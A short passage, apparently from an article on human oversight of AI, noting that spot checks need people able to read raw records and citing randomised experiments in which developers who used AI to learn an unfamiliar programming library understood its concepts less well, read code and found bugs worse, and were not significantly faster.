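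Spot checks also require people who can still read the raw record. Jeannot, like Park, worries that institutions will train fewer of them. Early evidence suggests the skill can weaken even among people who keep their jobs. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI did worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they were not significantly faster.
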